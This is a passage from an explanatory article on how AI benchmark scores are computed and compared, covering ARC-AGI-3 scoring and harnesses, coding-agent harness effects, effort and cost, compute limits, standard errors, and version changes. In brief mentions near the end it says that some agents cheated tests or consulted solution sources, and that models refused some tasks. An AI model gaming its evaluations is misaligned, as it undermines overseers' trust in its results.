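| 25 | 1.44 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 30 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5625 | 56% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.04 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops an agent once it uses five times as many actions as the baseline, so an agent that completes a level scores at least 4% on it.

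The score for a whole game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. The score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. If the agent takes 40 actions on level 4 of a six-level game and matches the baseline on the other five levels, it scores (17 + 4 × 0.5625) / 21, or 91.7%. If it never finishes level 6, it can score at most 15/21, or 71.4%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

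The original, stricter rule used the second-best person as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a level's score, and that one poor level kept an excellent player below 100% for the game. ARC Prize changed both the baseline and the cap in April 2026. With the higher cap, an agent that scores 115% on the other five levels of the example gets 100% for the game, despite its slow level 4.

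### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. In its data for the 25 public games, participants completed every level of a game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that these rules guarantee a high human score and punish anything slightly worse. The criticism is partly fair. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it, so an agent needs to finish every game at a typical successful player's pace to be sure of 100%. Few participants would have met that standard across the whole set. The square then widens the gap, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter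 of the credit. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026 and no leading model scored above 0.5%, the comparison with "100%" for people made the difference look larger than it was.

The grid format may also have lowered models' scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it had scored 0.4% on the official test. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. The public games are also easier than the private ones. ARC Prize doesn't think perception was the main obstacle. It points out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it had a specially designed harness.

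Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the second harness and at maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The limits in the scoring formula hide this lead, so the raw action counts are now more informative than the score.

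Once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

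### What test makers do when scores reach the top

ARC Prize created ARC-AGI-3 because models had caught up with its two predecessors. In both, the model had to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, and the second version had harder puzzles than the first. ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles helped models catch up. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. For the third version, ARC Prize switched from grid puzzles to games and made the private games different from the public ones.

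Other test makers keep the format and change the questions. FrontierMath gained a harder tier. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 questions from HLE. Its makers refined the questions with help from research communities and divided them equally between knowledge and reasoning. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves can therefore show whether it lacks facts or makes mistakes in deriving answers. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in its overall index, which no longer includes GPQA Diamond.

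CritPt also revised its problems. Artificial Analysis then made a harder subset of the new version, CritPt v2, by removing the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and keeping the other 40.

All seven models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full CritPt v2, yet no model has scored above 35.7% on the original. Part of this difference could come from faults in the original problems or answer key, clearer wording in v2, or different test conditions, since Artificial Analysis ran the original without an agent harness.

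### Whether a hard subset is fair

Choosing questions that models fail can create two problems, the first of which is bias against the models used for the selection. If two equally good models fail different questions and a tester keeps only the ones the first model failed, that model's recorded score drops to zero, while the second still gets many of them right. HLE filtered its questions with several models, which spreads this bias across them, and the bias matters less now that newer models have replaced those models.

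Artificial Analysis's rule for CritPt treats its seven models alike but may overstate how well others compare. Suppose one of the seven solves all 30 easy problems and 20 of the 40 hard ones, while an eighth model solves 27 easy problems and the same 20 hard ones. They score 71% and 67% on all 70 problems, but both score 50% on the hard subset. This effect is small if nearly every new model can solve the easy problems.

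Faulty questions are the more serious problem. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question looks hard and survives the selection. If a share f of the submitted questions is faulty and models solve a share p of the sound ones, the faulty share among the questions they fail is:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Suppose 2% of the questions are faulty and models never match a wrong key. If models can solve 80% of the sound questions, about 9% of the questions they fail are faulty. If they can solve 95%, the share rises to 29%. Selecting the questions that models fail therefore becomes less reliable as models improve.

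The hard subset of CritPt v2 has some protection from faulty problems, because the CritPt team revised them before Artificial Analysis selected the subset. But any remaining faults would affect scores more in the subset than in the full set. Four faulty problems would be 6% of the full set and 10% of the subset, so the highest score to expect from a perfect model would fall from 94% to 90%.

HLE-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because its makers refined the questions instead of choosing the ones that current models fail. All of its questions come from HLE, though, so HLE's original filter may still have left some faulty ones in the set. In any hard subset, a reference answer is more likely to be correct if at least one model has matched it, because a model is unlikely to match an incorrect exact answer by chance. Experts could therefore start by checking the questions that no model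 has solved.

### Beyond the answer key

FrontierMath and CritPt can only use problems with known answers, but in 2026 AI helped to produce new mathematics. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped to lower it to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps; one term in that bound had not changed for more than 80 years.

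*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites larger results that followed. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Another is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean 4, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. No benchmark with an answer key could have included these problems, because nobody had the answers.

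These results are better evidence of what AI can do at its best than a score of 97.6%, but they can't replace a benchmark. A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same model tried and failed to solve. People may also have chosen the problem or contributed ideas, and different models have rarely worked on the same problems under the same conditions. Passing a fixed test is less impressive, but it gives a success rate and allows comparisons between models.

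Kelly and colleagues at Google look for room for improvement on easy questions rather than hard ones. Their new benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four related questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra thinking helped much less than with text.

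## How much of a score comes from the harness, the effort setting and the machine?

On the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Few harness changes have that large an effect, and in coding most move a score by only a few points. The effort setting and the test computer's memory can also move a score by a few points, which is often enough to change the order of the leading models.

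### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness threw away

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how ARC Prize's harness handled the model's memory.

A language model keeps no memory between requests. It works from the text that the harness sends each time, and the length of that text is limited, so in a long game the harness may not be able to resend everything. ARC Prize's harness kept the model's moves and brief notes but discarded the private reasoning behind them. When this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

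Suppose the model works out on move 12 that stepping on a blue tile turns the walls. If it doesn't write this in its notes, it has to work it out again on move 13. Even if each of a screen's 4,096 cells takes only one character, 175,000 characters hold only 42 full screens, so by move 60 the screens that revealed the rule would be gone too.

OpenAI switched on two features it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record. Compaction summarises a record that has grown too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, the two features together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard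 had got past the first.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the unpublished ones, and it is hard to adjust for the difference. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, yet in the official harness Sol scored higher on them than on the unpublished games.

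### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory-management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the score and total cost of a run at each effort setting.

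| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

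The score rose steeply with effort from the low setting upwards in the Standard harness, but effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the 1.3-point difference between the high and max settings may be due to chance.

Higher effort usually made the run cheaper, probably because a model that plays well needs fewer moves and each move requires another request. The adapter also saved money. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

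The bottom row is surprising because the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, and the gain would have come mainly from how it keeps and summarises the record of the game.

Each of the 12 runs cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize's testing policy says it will spend on a single run. If ARC Prize enforced that cap on another model, the comparison would be unfair, because its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts uncompleted tasks as wrong.

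### Which harness gives the fairer score?

ARC Prize uses a common harness so that it can compare models under the same conditions and measure their intelligence rather than that of the people who built software around them. The Decoder reported that a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a familiar game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", built with as much human knowledge as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, soon after every leading model had scored below 1% on the official test.

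These results are a good reason to exclude harnesses designed around particular games, but a weak reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about ARC-AGI-3 and are useful in any long task. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet also rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

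Using the same harness for every model can also put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model that had learned to write every important discovery in its notes would lose much less from the removal. ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reason to publish the Standard score, but it doesn't make the harness equally suitable for every current model.

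OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings that match real use. This argument is strong for people who use ChatGPT or Codex, where both features are on, but weaker for a company that connects to the model through OpenAI's older interface or builds an agent without these features. OpenAI also investigated the harness after a disappointing score, which creates a risk of bias because developers have less reason to look for a fault that makes their score too high.

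Other companies can build better harnesses too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness made by Nvidia. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. For a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

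### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch table put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the harness.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
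| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished games and Sol scored 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. This is the only direct comparison of the two models on those games. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points. The split between model and harness would be different if Sol's harness were changed before the model. For example, if Sol also scored 38.3% on the unpublished games with OpenAI's settings, the harness would account for about 30 points and the new model for about 62. Astra is much better than Sol either way.

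ARC Prize says that it labels the harness for each result, but the summary list on its *Results* page for November 2026 doesn't mention harnesses. The list shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same column as Sol's 7.78%, which makes it easy to compare the scores without noticing that the harnesses differ. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter.

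### Harness effects in coding

Terminal-Bench's maintainers tested six models on version 2.1, running each in its developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, which the maintainers built. The scores come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which gives margins of error of two to three points.

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
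| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Five of the six models scored higher in their developer's harness, but Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower. The harness also changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 was just ahead of Claude Fable 5 when each ran in its own developer's harness, but about two points behind when both ran in Terminus 2.

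Some published gaps between harnesses are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It argues that such gaps are often bigger than the two to four points that researchers present as progress between models.

A weakness of most of these comparisons is that the testers ran each combination of model and harness only once or twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same test. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the result of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the test with nothing changed.

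Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the same benchmark. Averaged over the four, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model far more text at each step. But some pairs of model and harness worked unusually badly or well:

- With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two. Some of the model's replies hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue.
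- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, averaged over two runs.

A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can lower a score much more. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who saw only the lower figure might wrongly blame the model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models in three harnesses, also finds a small average effect. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. But the harness can still matter to an individual developer, since one of the models, Inkling, scored about six to seven points lower in the Pi harness than in the other two.

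The harness may affect a model's reliability more than its best result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own harness. The models ranked in the same order in every harness, and their best results from three attempts hardly changed. But Kimi-K2.7-Code's average over three attempts was clearly better in OpenCode and in its developer's harness than in Claude Code.

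The harness also affects cost. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that each harness tends to fail in its own ways, whichever model it runs. OpenCode, for example, often kept the model looping without doing anything until time ran out. Vats and Golev recommend choosing a model and harness together, within a fixed budget of tokens and time.

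The effects are smaller in coding, probably in part because the work stays on the computer. A coding agent that loses part of its history can reopen the file or run the program again, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player cannot look back at a screen that the harness has deleted.

Epoch AI considers commercial products such as Claude Code necessary for measuring what the best models can do, but warns that they make results harder to reproduce. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, so two tests that name the same harness but not its version may have used different software.

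### Reasoning effort and the cost of a task

Higher effort settings generally use more tokens, and developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2's average cost per FrontierCode 2.0 task rose from $6.72 at High effort to $44.70 at Max. Franzen reports that the model scored lower at Max than at the cheaper Xhigh setting.

Less effort also worked better on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 to say that the model did best there at high effort, not at max.

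Extra thinking can lower a model's score if it uses up the time or output the model is allowed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time limit or its output limit. On FrontierCode, a model that keeps working might also change more of the program than the maintainer wanted and score zero. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as a typical successful one. Harder tasks take longer, so this doesn't prove that long runs cause failure, but failed runs clearly account for a lot of the text produced.

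Developers don't always compare models at the same effort setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares Fable's FrontierCode 2.0 score at Xhigh with Gemini 4 Carbon's at Medium. Carbon might score higher with more effort, or it might score lower, as Fable does at Max.

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Fable 5.2's standard prices are twice those of Claude Opus 5.5. But on FrontierCode, Fable at High effort scored nearly the same as Opus at Max and cost about half as much per task, so it must have used far fewer tokens.

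Agents also read much more than they write, because the harness resends the growing history at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* shows 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens across its tests, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Developers charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and stored. Fable 5.2's input costs $8 per million tokens at full price and $0.20 from the cache. The input for Artificial Analysis' tests would therefore cost about $226,000 with no caching and about $5,700 if all of it came from the cache, while the output would cost $11,000 in both cases.

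A lower cache price can make a model look more efficient even when it does the same amount of work. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that the average cost per task on a version of FrontierCode 1.1 fell from $5.84 with Fable 5 to $2.68 with Fable 5.1. The scores were almost the same, and Cognition attributes the saving to the new cache prices.

### Reading a plot of score against cost

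Testers often plot scores on the vertical axis and cost per task on the horizontal axis, so the best results are at the top left. ARC Prize draws a line connecting a model's results at different effort settings. The line typically rises and then flattens as reasoning time increases.

The points in the next table come from Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models*. Cursor makes a coding tool and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench.

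| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Max | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Claude Opus 5, Max | 70.0% | $8.23 |
| Claude Opus 5, Extra High | 69.3% | $7.35 |
| Claude Fable 5, Extra High | 68.4% | $11.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Max | 67.2% | $5.69 |

A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point offers at least the same score for less money. Of these five points, only Fable 5 at Extra High is off the frontier, because Opus 5 at Extra High scores higher and costs $4.38 less. Fable 5 at Max is on the frontier because it has the highest score. But it beats Opus 5 at Max by only half a point and costs $9.09 more per task, so few buyers would choose it on these figures.

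Each score reflects both the model and its harness. Princeton University's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 42.22% on CORE-Bench Hard with an agent built for that benchmark, at a cost of $152.66, and 31.11% with a general agent, at a cost of $112.38. Neither result was on the Pareto frontier.

A plot of cost also leaves out how long tasks take. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.2 at maximum effort averaged 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models.

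### Memory, processors and time

Anthropic measured how much the test computer affects scores by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six resource configurations, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. Each container has an amount of memory reserved for it and a limit at which the computer shuts it down. In the strictest configuration, Anthropic set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. It then raised the limits in steps and finally removed them.

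| Resources allowed | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | too small to distinguish from chance |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost four. Preventing crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic found that the extra memory also let the agent use methods that had not been possible before.

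One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics with only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favors methods that use little memory, and raising it allows the heavier methods to succeed too.

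On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, the effect was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the service running the model slows down when busy.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify the amount of resources reserved and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at either end are about the same. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the reserved amount met both conditions. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points until the testers have documented and matched their resource settings. That threshold is a rough guide, because it comes mainly from one benchmark and from tests of Claude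 models.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used this method for version 4.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. He gave the tasks much more time, processor power and memory than they were expected to need, so that the maintainers could choose limits that would not affect the scores. They set the eight-hour time limit this way, but their announcement doesn't give the processor and memory limits.

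Claude Fable 5's score rose from 34.1% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, and the maintainers' removal of eight tasks can explain only part of the rise. A score of 34.1% on the original 74 tasks is about 25 solved tasks. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight removed tasks, solving 25 of the remaining 66 would give it only about 38%. The other six points or so must come from the looser limits, the 19 repaired tasks or chance.

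## When does a difference between two models' scores mean something?

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the 2.1-point gap is about 1.4 tasks. Even with the same harness, settings and computer, the order could have changed if the testers had rerun the tasks or if the benchmark's maintainers had chosen a different set of 66.

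### Two sources of chance

An agent's results vary between runs of the same task, and running more trials reduces this run-to-run variation.

The choice of tasks also involves luck. Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks are a small sample of everything people do at a terminal. If two of them involve music notation, a model that happens to be good at it can gain up to three points. Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove this advantage, but adding more tasks reduces it.

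A company choosing a model for its own work has to consider that a different set of 66 tasks might have given a different result, because its work isn't among the tasks tested. Someone who only wants to know which model would win if the same 66 tasks were run again can ignore this.

Three sets of results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show how much a small gap can vary:

| Source | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap |
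|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table | 57.9% | 55.8% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench leaderboard | 58.2% | 57.9% | 0.3 points |
| Artificial Analysis | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1 points |

Astra leads on the leaderboard, in OpenAI's table and in Artificial Analysis's test. But with five trials per task, its lead is one pass out of 330 trials on the leaderboard and seven passes in OpenAI's table. The wider lead in Artificial Analysis's test may partly reflect that test's different harness.

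### The standard error on 66 tasks

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the tester would get with unlimited data. The simplest estimate treats each task as one draw, like the toss of a coin that lands heads 57.9% of the time. If p is the score and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.579 × 0.421 / 66) = 6.1 points

Fable 5.1's score has almost the same standard error. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(6.1² + 6.1²), or about 8.6 points. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors, here 17 points, before they rule out chance. The gap in OpenAI's table is a quarter of one standard error.

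The 6.1 points are an upper estimate, because the formula assumes a single trial per task. Each task has its own chance of success, and the total variance p × (1 − p) splits into two parts. One part, B, comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. The other, W, comes from trials of the same task that end differently. With k trials per task, the standard error is:

√((B + W / k) / n)

More trials shrink only the second part. If a model always passed or always failed each task, W would be zero and repeating the trials would add no information.

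The Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives Astra's score as 58.2% ± 2.8 and describes the margin as "reflecting run-to-run variance". The margin therefore covers variation from rerunning the same 66 tasks, but not variation from the maintainers' choice of tasks. The page doesn't specify whether ±2.8 is one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. But with five trials per task, the standard error from reruns cannot exceed 2.7 points at Astra's score. All 23 margins on the leaderboard are above the limit for that model's score, so they are probably 95% intervals.

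On that reading, Astra's standard error from reruns is about 1.4 points. Including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks raises it to about 5.4, close to the simple estimate of 6.1. Even with unlimited reruns it would stay above 5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 66 tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the same leaderboard with 64.8% ± 3.1, 6.6 points more than Astra. The combined margin for reruns is √(3.1² + 2.8²), or about 4.2 points, so Opus 5.5 would probably score higher again on these tasks. It is much less certain that it would also score higher on 66 new tasks, because the gap is less than one standard error when the error includes variation from the choice of tasks, at least if the two scores are treated as independent.

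OpenAI reports a model's best score across effort settings, which biases the score slightly upward. If a model performs equally well at five settings, each with a rerun error of 1.4 points, the highest of the five results will be about 1.6 points too high on average. The bias largely cancels in a comparison if both models ran at the same number of settings, but not if one ran at five and the other at one.

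### Comparing models task by task

Two models that take the same test aren't independent, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each task. If b is the number of tasks that only model A solves, and c the number that only model B solves, the standard error of the gap is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, appear only in the total n. Here are two invented comparisons, with one trial per task:

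| 66 tasks | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 29 | 33 |
| Only A solves | 9 | 5 |
| Only B solves | 1 | 4 |
| Neither solves | 27 | 24 |
| A's lead | 12.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error, scores treated as independent | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Standard error, paired | 4.6 points | 4.5 points |

If the scores are treated as independent, A's 12.1-point lead is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Pairing the scores by task raises it to 2.7 standard errors. The models disagreed on ten tasks and A won nine of them, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. The 1.5-point lead could easily be chance even with pairing, because the models disagreed on nine tasks and split them five to four, which is as even as a split of nine can be.

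When each task has several trials, the tester subtracts one model's pass rate from the other's on each of the 66 tasks. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those 66 differences divided by √66. Pairing the results by task lowers the standard error most when the models tend to fail the same tasks, and only a little when their strengths are very different.

A launch table prints only totals, so its readers can't compare models task by task. Terminal-Bench's maintainers store the leaderboard's trial data on a site called the Harbor Hub, which makes that comparison possible for those runs. Even then, a gap of 2.1 points would need a much bigger test to reach two standard errors. If the models disagreed as often as in the invented example, it would take about 1,200 tasks with pairing and about 4,300 without.

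### Why scores from different versions don't mix

When two scores come from different versions of a benchmark, the change of version is a bigger problem than statistical error. On Terminal-Bench, how testers should treat old results depends on which digit of the version number changed.

| Digit | Typical changes | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New or removed tasks, reworded instructions, different time or memory limits | Rerun the agents |
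| Second | A fix to a test that was too strict or that agents could cheat | Regrade the saved work |
| Third | Better documentation, or a fixed version number for a piece of outside software | Reuse the scores |

Moving from 3.0 to 4.0 required a rerun because the maintainers changed both the set of tasks and the resources. They dropped the saturated tasks, the tasks with public solutions, two tasks with unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two that models had refused. Dropping a refused task helps the models that had refused it.

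Six models ran on both versions in the same harnesses. The 3.0 scores are those that Terminal-Bench published when it released that version.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
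| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

The update from version 3.0 to 4.0 changed models' scores by different amounts, from −2.2 to +10.7 points, so readers can't convert old scores by adding a constant. GPT-5.6 Sol also lost its narrow lead over Claude Fable 5. Comparing scores from different versions can even reverse a clear result. Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on both versions, scoring 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, but its version 3.0 score is almost two points below Fable 5's version 4.0 score.

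Smaller revisions to a benchmark can also make scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, which Cognition calls the Main set. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, so a model could score lower on it with the same patches. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% on the Main set of version 1.1 but has no score for Opus 4.8. Subtracting 34.3 from 53.4 would combine the improvement between the models with the effect of the rule change.

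### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A composite score combines several benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each with a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks × runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 × 1 |
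| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 × 1 |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 |

Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific tasks done at a terminal. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions. Ten of its 15 percentage points of weight are for correct answers, and the other five are for declining to answer instead of inventing an answer when the model lacks the facts.

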